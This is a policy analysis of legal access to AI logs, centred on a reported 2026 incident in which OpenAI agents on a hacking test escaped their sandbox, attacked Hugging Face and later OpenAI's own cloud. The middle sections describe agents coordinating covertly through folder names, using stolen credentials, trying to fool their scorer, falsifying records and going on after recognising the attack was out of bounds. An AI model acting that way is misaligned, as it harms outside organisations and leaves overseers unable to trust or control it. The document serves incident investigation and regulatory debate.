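### Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Claude

When the Commission designated ChatGPT, no other chatbot had its own designation. The DSA still partly covers some other chatbots because they are built into designated services. The Commission had said in 2025 that large AI models could come under the law in this way, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*.

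| Chatbot | Designated service it is built into | What remains doubtful or outside |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google Search, through AI Overviews | The separate Gemini app |
| Grok | X | The separate Grok app |
| Meta AI | Facebook and Instagram | Its use in private WhatsApp chats; the separate Meta AI app |
| Claude | None run by Anthropic | The Claude app |

Grok is the clearest case. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems, so it already treats the chatbot as relevant to X's duties. Grok also answers people in public posts on X, which researchers can request under Article 40(12). Lorente and Gardhouse note that in 2025 Meta began showing users' shared Meta AI conversations in a public feed, which arguably made that part of the chatbot an online platform.

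The standalone Gemini and Claude apps can also search the web, so they could come under the same rules as ChatGPT if they reach the user threshold. The Commission has so far relied heavily on companies' own figures, and a company that does not consider its chatbot a search engine has little reason to count its search users. But the Commission can ask for the number, and can use other evidence if it doubts the answer.

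## The Hugging Face investigation: access by a company's invitation

Neither data protection law nor the Digital Services Act covered the internal run logs from the Hugging Face break-in. California's incident-reporting law did not apply either, because it covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, could read the logs only because OpenAI invited them to.

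### The break-in

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 exercises. In each, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Many of the exercises are probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% are, and OpenAI reports that there are 198 exercises that none of its models has ever solved. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal prototype that it had trained to be highly persistent. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

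OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. But they all installed software from one shared store, and the break-in began there:

- **8 July.** An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in the store and that other agents could see the folders' names. Agents began using the names as messages.
- **10 July.** An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others.
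- **11 July.** The same agent uploaded a rigged dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose private files. About 11 hours later, agents were running their own commands on those servers.
- **13 July.** Hugging Face locked the agents out. By then they had run code on 41 of its server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not know whose.
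- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe.
- **20 July.** While looking into an alert about other activity, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had by then gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI soon came under pressure to explain itself, including from other AI executives. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), published on 24 July, reports that the company promised a technical report and that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still going on. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed terms with METR.

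### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research conducted the investigation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them?
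2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed the day before for any investigation of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which could shift some of the blame to the people who wrote the test. It was still a fair question, since METR concluded that impossible exercises had led agents to look for ways to cheat.

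OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator access to the software store, and 13 July, when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. Those dates make sense for a study of the attack, but they exclude the first message boards, which agents had set up in May, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

The agreement also barred METR from assessing OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or its plans for preventing another. METR also could not ask whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

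The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol but not the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible way to treat a dangerous model, but it prevented outsiders from rerunning the test to see whether the prototype would do the same thing again.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let METR publish 30 of them, so the public version paraphrases many of the others. OpenAI removed details of how it had trained the prototype, how long the transcripts were and how often the agents' computers had reset themselves.

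METR had one protection against misleading cuts. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording that told readers so. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the text mention the removal, METR could have warned readers in a statement on the front page. In the published statement, METR says that, beyond the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers have to trust METR's judgment of what was important.

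### The material and the AI that read it

The investigators received a copy of the agents' main message board as 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. They pieced the entries together into about 70,000 messages and files. Each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts recorded one agent's reasoning and actions.

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then, when METR asked for more, about 200 others. On 3 August METR proposed a much broader set. OpenAI replied that this would take considerable extra time, and the two sides proceeded with the existing transcripts. During the second visit METR found signs that most of the attack was missing from them. OpenAI repeated the check and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the METR team back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. METR estimates that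 the final collection covers slightly more than 90% of what agents did on the message board.

If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, METR's report would have covered less than half of the attack. METR told OpenAI at that stage that it could not draw confident conclusions. It learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. Investigators therefore need to check logs against other evidence, although OpenAI maintains that no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

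Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were 3 million, one person reading full time would need about a hundred years to read them all. METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which took about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. At roughly $300, reading a single transcript cost about six times as much as running Clio on 100,000 chatbot conversations. Few universities could pay for an investigation on this scale, and a company that supplies the computing can also limit it. OpenAI raised METR's limit tenfold over the three visits.

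The model's work was poor in places. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. It also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second copy of the model review the case, and its review stated that the first copy might have made the agent's conduct sound too serious.

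Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the transcripts, had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying about them but is not confident that it would have. The team checked samples by hand where it could, but the model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. By the end, the investigators lacked time more than data. METR ran twelve searches for particular kinds of behaviour across the whole collection but had little time to read the results of three of them.

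### What the logs added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI and METR published their reports on the same day, 26 August, and METR had not seen OpenAI's in advance. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's 37-page report covers the whole affair, from the events before the attack to the company's response. METR's 91-page report covers a shorter period but describes in much more detail what the agents wrote to one another.

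The two reports differ most clearly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. But METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise two days before the break-in, within hours of finding one another. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

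METR had its AI analyst classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It judged that understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The team did not check these labels closely, and many agents had both motives. But the overall finding also rests on the agents' messages and on the projects they had been working on for two days. It matters for prevention, because a company that believed the agents were stealing answers might simply hide the answers better, which would not have removed the main reason for this attack. (OpenAI had never switched on the check that worried the agents. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.)

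The logs also showed how the agents organised themselves. About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. When agents had nearly used up their computing budgets, others recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own exercises. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) highlighted a message asking one recruit to accept "permadeath".

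METR searched all the transcripts and found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one explained why it continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A company that saw only the commands these agents ran would not have known that they recognised the attack as out of bounds, and might have treated it as a misunderstanding of the instructions.

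OpenAI's report describes events that METR could not examine. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to agents on ExploitGym that were using the software store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to take control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Why they did not is probably the most important question about the company's own conduct, and outsiders have only OpenAI's account of it.

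Other questions remain open even within the agreed dates. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects an outside process shut them down but does not know what it was. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR describes the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified flaw, but does not reproduce them. The two reports also disagree on small points. METR reports that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14.

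It is also unclear how the prototype came to behave this way. OpenAI searched its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training, partly because the model was sometimes rewarded for them. That explanation is plausible, and it reflects poorly on the company. But METR was not allowed to investigate the causes, so nobody outside OpenAI has tested it.

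### How independent was it?

Critics objected that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation sets the dates, agrees the questions and can cut the report. They also thought that three people and six days were far too few. The strongest evidence for their view is a footnote in which METR acknowledges that its awareness that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again affected its judgment during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter without that concern.

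One argument for negotiated access is speed. The investigators were at OpenAI's offices eight days after the company disclosed the incident, and they published four weeks later. By comparison, European regulators had not yet approved any vetted researcher.

OpenAI's cooperation was just as important. Nine of its researchers spoke to the team in some depth, and one helped examine nearly 19 million further entries from the software store to check that they contained no messages. OpenAI also supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, because the ordinary filters had interfered with the analysis of hacking. A company under a court order would have had little reason to do more than the order required. METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent", which seems right for access to the raw reasoning of misbehaving agents.

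METR's terms with companies have varied. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) concerned OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could retrain one of its open-weight models to do dangerous things. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for the text it published. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see confidential evidence about their control of AI agents. The companies could decide which of that evidence became public but, according to METR, had no editorial control. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that this deeper access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The Hugging Face terms were closer to the 2026 terms than to the 2025 agreement. But each company decides its terms each time, and nothing prevents it from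 going back to stricter ones.

A later project at Anthropic shows how much a company can withhold even when it accepts an unwelcome conclusion. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

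Anthropic allowed METR to publish those findings but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up their AI research. This is a better reason than embarrassment, since a safety group would not want to spread a method for faster AI research. But the removal also leaves outsiders unable to check an estimate with large consequences. Readers of the Hugging Face report can at least compare METR's conclusions with dozens of the agents' own messages.

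Negotiated access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job.

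Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. No outsider has the evidence to decide between them. But the effect on colleagues doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who is unsure what she may tell METR will probably say less in the next investigation.

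### METR's proposal and the air-accident model

Just before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed how companies should handle cases in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to record these cases systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such cases in its Frontier Risk Report, including cases in which agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

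An investigation would first determine which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned and whether they would have gone further. Investigators would then look for the root cause by searching the training data for similar behaviour and checking whether particular training runs had rewarded it. In the most thorough version, the developer would retrain the model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour went away. Investigators would also judge whether the company's remedy dealt with the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

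It got roughly the narrower version at OpenAI. The table compares the proposal and the actual terms with the legal powers of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents.

| | METR's proposal | METR at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing what failed | Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | May inspect and test the aircraft and its parts |
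| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | Sets of transcripts that OpenAI chose to supply | May inspect any related record and issue subpoenas |
| Witnesses | Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, with the company's consent | May compel testimony |
| Underlying causes | Search the training data; perhaps retrain the model | Excluded | May examine design, manufacture and maintenance |
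| The company's remedy | Assess whether it would work | Excluded | May recommend changes but not order them |

METR's proposal would give investigators about as much technical access as the NTSB has, but an airline, unlike an AI company, cannot refuse. It must preserve the wreckage and flight recorders until the board takes charge of them, and the board decides which questions to pursue. The manufacturer and the airline usually take part because the board needs their engineers, but they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They can propose findings but cannot delete the board's findings.

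American law also protects the companies and crews that the board investigates. Nobody can use the board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to keep quiet. The board may not release cockpit voice recordings, though it publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. It can disclose trade secrets only in limited circumstances, for instance to protect public safety after hearing the company's objections. An AI investigator could treat agents' raw reasoning similarly. The investigator would still consider OpenAI's wish to protect its training methods, but OpenAI would no longer decide how many passages the public could read.

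The comparison is weaker on expertise. The NTSB has investigated air accidents for decades and has its own laboratories, whereas METR had to borrow the computing and the AI analyst from the company it was investigating. A public body with legal powers but no such resources might get every transcript and be unable to make sense of them. The European Commission will face the same difficulty. It plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December.

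A body with the NTSB's powers could have questioned the staff who let the test continue on 27 June, and it could have asked for the logs from 19 July. It might not have reached OpenAI's offices any sooner than METR did, however.

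## Incident reporting laws in the United States

Incident reporting laws require companies to tell the government when something has gone badly wrong. California has had such a law for AI since 1 January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and members of Congress have introduced a similar federal bill. California's law does not require companies to show their logs to anyone. A right to see logs would fit naturally into these laws, since logs are the best evidence of what happened.

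### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

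Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. METR needed about 1,300 transcripts to explain the Hugging Face break-in. If that incident had qualified, the company might have had to report only that it lost control of a model in internal use from 8 to 13 July 2026, and that agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's servers.

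Few people would see even a short incident report, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. If companies report only two incidents in a year, the summary can't include much detail about either without revealing which companies were involved.

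The maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't.

SB 53 requires companies to keep only one kind of record, the unredacted version of any safety document they redact before publishing. They must keep it for five years. A company could delete every transcript of an incident after reporting it without violating SB 53, although other laws against destroying evidence might apply.

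The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such an employee could therefore describe alarming transcripts to the attorney general, but the law would not protect an employee who described them to an outside group such as METR.

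### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, two of which depend on "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

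| What counts as an incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), causing death or injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes actual harm | A cyberattack without human oversight, but with far too little damage |
| Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
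| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

SB 53's deception clause may be relevant because agents had set out to fool the scorer and some had falsified their own records. The clause has an exception, but it covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception is narrower than that and appears only in the deception clause.

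OpenAI would have better arguments than that exception. It maintains that the falsified records did not affect the logs its monitors see, so it could deny that the agents subverted its monitoring. It could also deny that cheating on a test made a disaster with 50 deaths materially more likely. But hundreds of agents had joined an unsupervised cyberattack, a kind of conduct the law associates with catastrophe. A regulator could reasonably decide either way, but it would first need to know what the agents had done to their records and why.

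Two California Assembly committees held a hearing on 10 August, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*. The agenda listed Anthropic, OpenAI, the Office of Emergency Services and the security company Palo Alto Networks as witnesses (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR did not publish its findings about the falsified records until 16 days after the hearing.

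The hearing exposed a basic difficulty with the deception clause, which is that a company's duty to report can depend on the contents of logs only the company can read. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair account of the law, but it does not address whether companies are complying.

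The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had earlier proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required yearly audits by outsiders, and Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. But the auditors might have helped an investigator most, since a report to the state would not by itself have included the logs.

### The attorney general's investigation

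California has made more progress with its general law enforcement powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). SB 53 itself contains no power to demand documents.

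California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

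A subpoena can cover matters that METR had agreed not to examine, including why staff let the test continue after the alert on 27 June. But this one came ten weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and five weeks after METR published its report. An attorney general also gathers evidence to win a case, so researchers may see only what the two sides file in open court, and a settlement could keep most of the evidence private. Mission Local reports that members of Congress who asked OpenAI for key records without a subpoena had little success.

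### New York, companion chatbots and the federal bill

| | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | California's SB 1119 | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Frontier models | Frontier models | Companion chatbots and children | Frontier models |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | A complaints system for the public, in an earlier version | Within 72 hours |
| Outside audits | No | Not among its main duties | Yes, confidential | Yes, for larger developers |
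| Duty to preserve logs | No | Not among its main duties | Unclear | Only material that supports an assessment |
| Access to logs | None | Not among its main duties | Perhaps for auditors | For auditors; in some cases for the government |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The act's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but a report contains the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. A law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), explains that the final version also aligned some key definitions with California's. A break-in that injured nobody might therefore raise the same doubts in New York.

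The law firm Davis Polk summarises the duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents. None of these gives an outsider access to logs. But the Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, which it might use to ask for fuller reports.

SB 1119 covers companion chatbots, which people use for company or emotional support. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a yearly assessment of risks to children and an independent audit of the operator's compliance. An auditor might well need to read conversations to judge compliance, but the audit report is confidential.

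A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes two further measures: a public system for complaints to the attorney general, and a process for "qualified researchers". If the researcher process is in the final law and covers chat logs, it will matter more to academics than the audits. Industry groups objected that the bill was burdensome, and another analysis, by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, records a complaint that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

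The most ambitious proposal is a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The House referred the bill to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53 but removes the injury requirement from two of its four clauses, so "loss of control" of a model is enough by itself. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after it had reasonable grounds to believe one had happened. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly count, although the bill does not define loss of control, and a company could argue that a model exploring a test environment is still under control.

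The bill's reports would be nearly as brief as California's unless regulators asked for more. Its audit provisions are more useful to someone who wants logs:

- **Large developers**, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit. The auditor could see all the records it reasonably needed, but the company could make it work on the premises and forbid it to copy anything.
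- **Very large developers**, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need continuing checks by a government-licensed organisation. It would see unredacted records and have to disclose any material limit on its access. The government could order an extra assessment after an incident.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, criticizes the bill for providing "no subpoenas, no document demands". This criticism is fair for smaller developers but too broad for the very large ones (about five companies, by the commentary's estimate), because the official in charge could obtain the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials on request, and these could include logs.

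The bill would require those supporting materials to be kept for five years, but this would preserve only the logs that support an assessment. If METR had based an assessment on the incomplete transcripts that OpenAI first supplied, the rule would have protected those transcripts but not the missing ones. Assessment materials held by the government would also be exempt from freedom of information requests, so academics could not use the bill to get them.

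The bill would prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the bill's targets. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, California probably could not amend SB 53 to require developers to preserve logs. General laws and laws protecting minors would survive, which should leave Bonta's subpoena power and at least most of SB 1119 intact.

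### The case for reporting near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

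The Aviation Safety Reporting System, funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts call the sender if they have questions, then remove names and other identifying details. They alert the aviation authorities to urgent hazards and put many of the accounts in a public database.

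If a pilot breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine her or suspend her licence, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

NASA has received more than two million reports, many about events that hurt nobody and that a law like SB 53 would not cover. The Canary Institute's commentary links this approach to a rate of about one fatal accident per 100 million flights, but it gives no source for that figure, and better aircraft, training and air traffic control have also made flying safer. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can't show how common a mistake is, but it does record that the mistake happens and how people came to make it, which is often enough to redesign a chart or a procedure.

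AI companies have near misses too, such as the agents' message board that OpenAI's staff found on 27 June. A 72-hour rule that covered such events would have required a report by 30 June. The report might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have given someone outside OpenAI eleven days to ask why the test was still running.

House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would also create a voluntary system, with NIST, the government's standards institute, collecting reports of AI flaws and failures and developing a national database. This resembles aviation's incident reporting system, but a written account of an AI failure is a poor substitute for the log. A pilot's memory may be the only evidence of what she was thinking, whereas an AI agent's transcript may record its motive, as METR found at OpenAI.

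### Objections to a lower threshold

Regulators could receive more reports than they can review. Suppose a company runs 10 million agent tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 the agent gets around a restriction. If an official spent an hour on each of the resulting 100 daily incidents, the state would need 13 full-time staff for this company alone. A sensible rule would require individual reports only for the more serious cases, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems or falsifying its records, and periodic counts of the rest.

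Counts of reported incidents can mislead. The Canary Institute's commentary notes that a company under pressure to report every escape might train models that don't try to escape, or models that try only when nobody is watching, and that "from outside, both look like fewer reports." An investigator would need a sample of logs, including some that no monitor had flagged, to have much chance of telling which had happened.

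Liability is the most serious objection. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and California sued OpenAI in November. Another company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to say as little as possible and to interpret "loss of control" narrowly. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests but gives the companies that file them no immunity.

Aviation's immunity protects individuals who admit to accidental mistakes. Extending it to AI companies would go too far, because a company that harms someone should not escape a lawsuit by reporting the incident. A better compromise would bar litigants from using the report as evidence but leave the logs available to courts. The company could then write candidly, and the victim would lose no evidence that existed before the report. The law could also protect individual employees who report near misses.

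Attackers could also learn from a report how to repeat an incident. The agents escaped OpenAI's test environment through an unknown flaw in its software store, and anyone else using that software would have needed time to fix it. This justifies secrecy until a fix is available. SB 53's exemption from public records requests has no time limit, so it covers even reports of flaws that were fixed years ago.

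Smaller companies also worry about cost. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to make companies monitor new models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, thinks such rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Keeping the logs of a past incident would cost far less than monitoring every training run.

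### From a report to the logs

California already has a law for fairground rides that combines incident reporting with the preservation of evidence. A ride operator must telephone the state immediately after a death, an injury that needs more than first aid, or a major mechanical failure, even if nobody was hurt, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 7914*. The same section, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires that evidence of an accident's cause be preserved for investigators and lets a state inspector examine the ride once a report arrives.

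An equivalent law for AI would need four additions to SB 53:

1. **A trigger that does not depend on injury.** It should cover an agent that enters systems without permission, escapes a test environment or tampers with its own records.
2. **An immediate hold on deletion.** From the moment the company suspects an incident, it would have to keep the prompts, chains of thought, tool calls, monitoring alerts and messages between agents, along with the model version involved.
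3. **A right to follow up.** The state, or an investigator it appoints, could choose which logs to examine and question staff about gaps, with daily fines for refusal.
4. **A route for researchers.** The state would publish an account of each case once it was safe to do so, and approved researchers could apply to study the preserved logs in a secure environment.

The hold on deleting logs has to begin before the developer files its report. Suppose a developer deletes API logs after 30 days and discovers on day 20 that a customer's agent damaged another firm's database. A report filed at California's 15-day deadline would arrive on day 35, five days after the developer had deleted the logs. The hold should also bind the firm that deployed the agent, since a developer with a zero-retention contract may have no text to preserve.

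A hold would keep personal data longer than users expect, so it should cover only the accounts and period connected with the incident. Internal run logs raise fewer privacy concerns because they usually contain no customer conversations. Outsiders also currently have less right to see these logs than any others, so legislators would do well to start with them.

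## What European regulators can demand under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand records directly from the companies that build frontier models. California's SB 53 gives the state no power to demand documents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing to answer.

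These powers apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Developers of the most capable ones have extra duties. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the dangers these developers must address, including loss of control and cyber offence. The AI Act is therefore a much better fit for misaligned agents than the Digital Services Act.

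The AI Act mentions logs only in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. For other systems, access to logs depends on how broadly one reads the Act.

| Part of the Act | Usage logs | Internal run logs |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91: demands for information | Probably, in small samples | Probably, unless the research exemption applies |
| Article 92: evaluation of a model | Not directly | Only logs of the evaluators' own tests |
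| Article 55: incident reports | A description | A description, if the Act covers the model |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26(6): high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | No |

### Demanding information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the safety documents that developers must already write, plus "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

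"Any additional information" is broad enough to include logs if the Commission can name the duty that the logs would help it check. This is easiest for logs of internal runs, because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, and a transcript may be the best evidence of what a test revealed. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission could ask about matters that METR's terms excluded, such as the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

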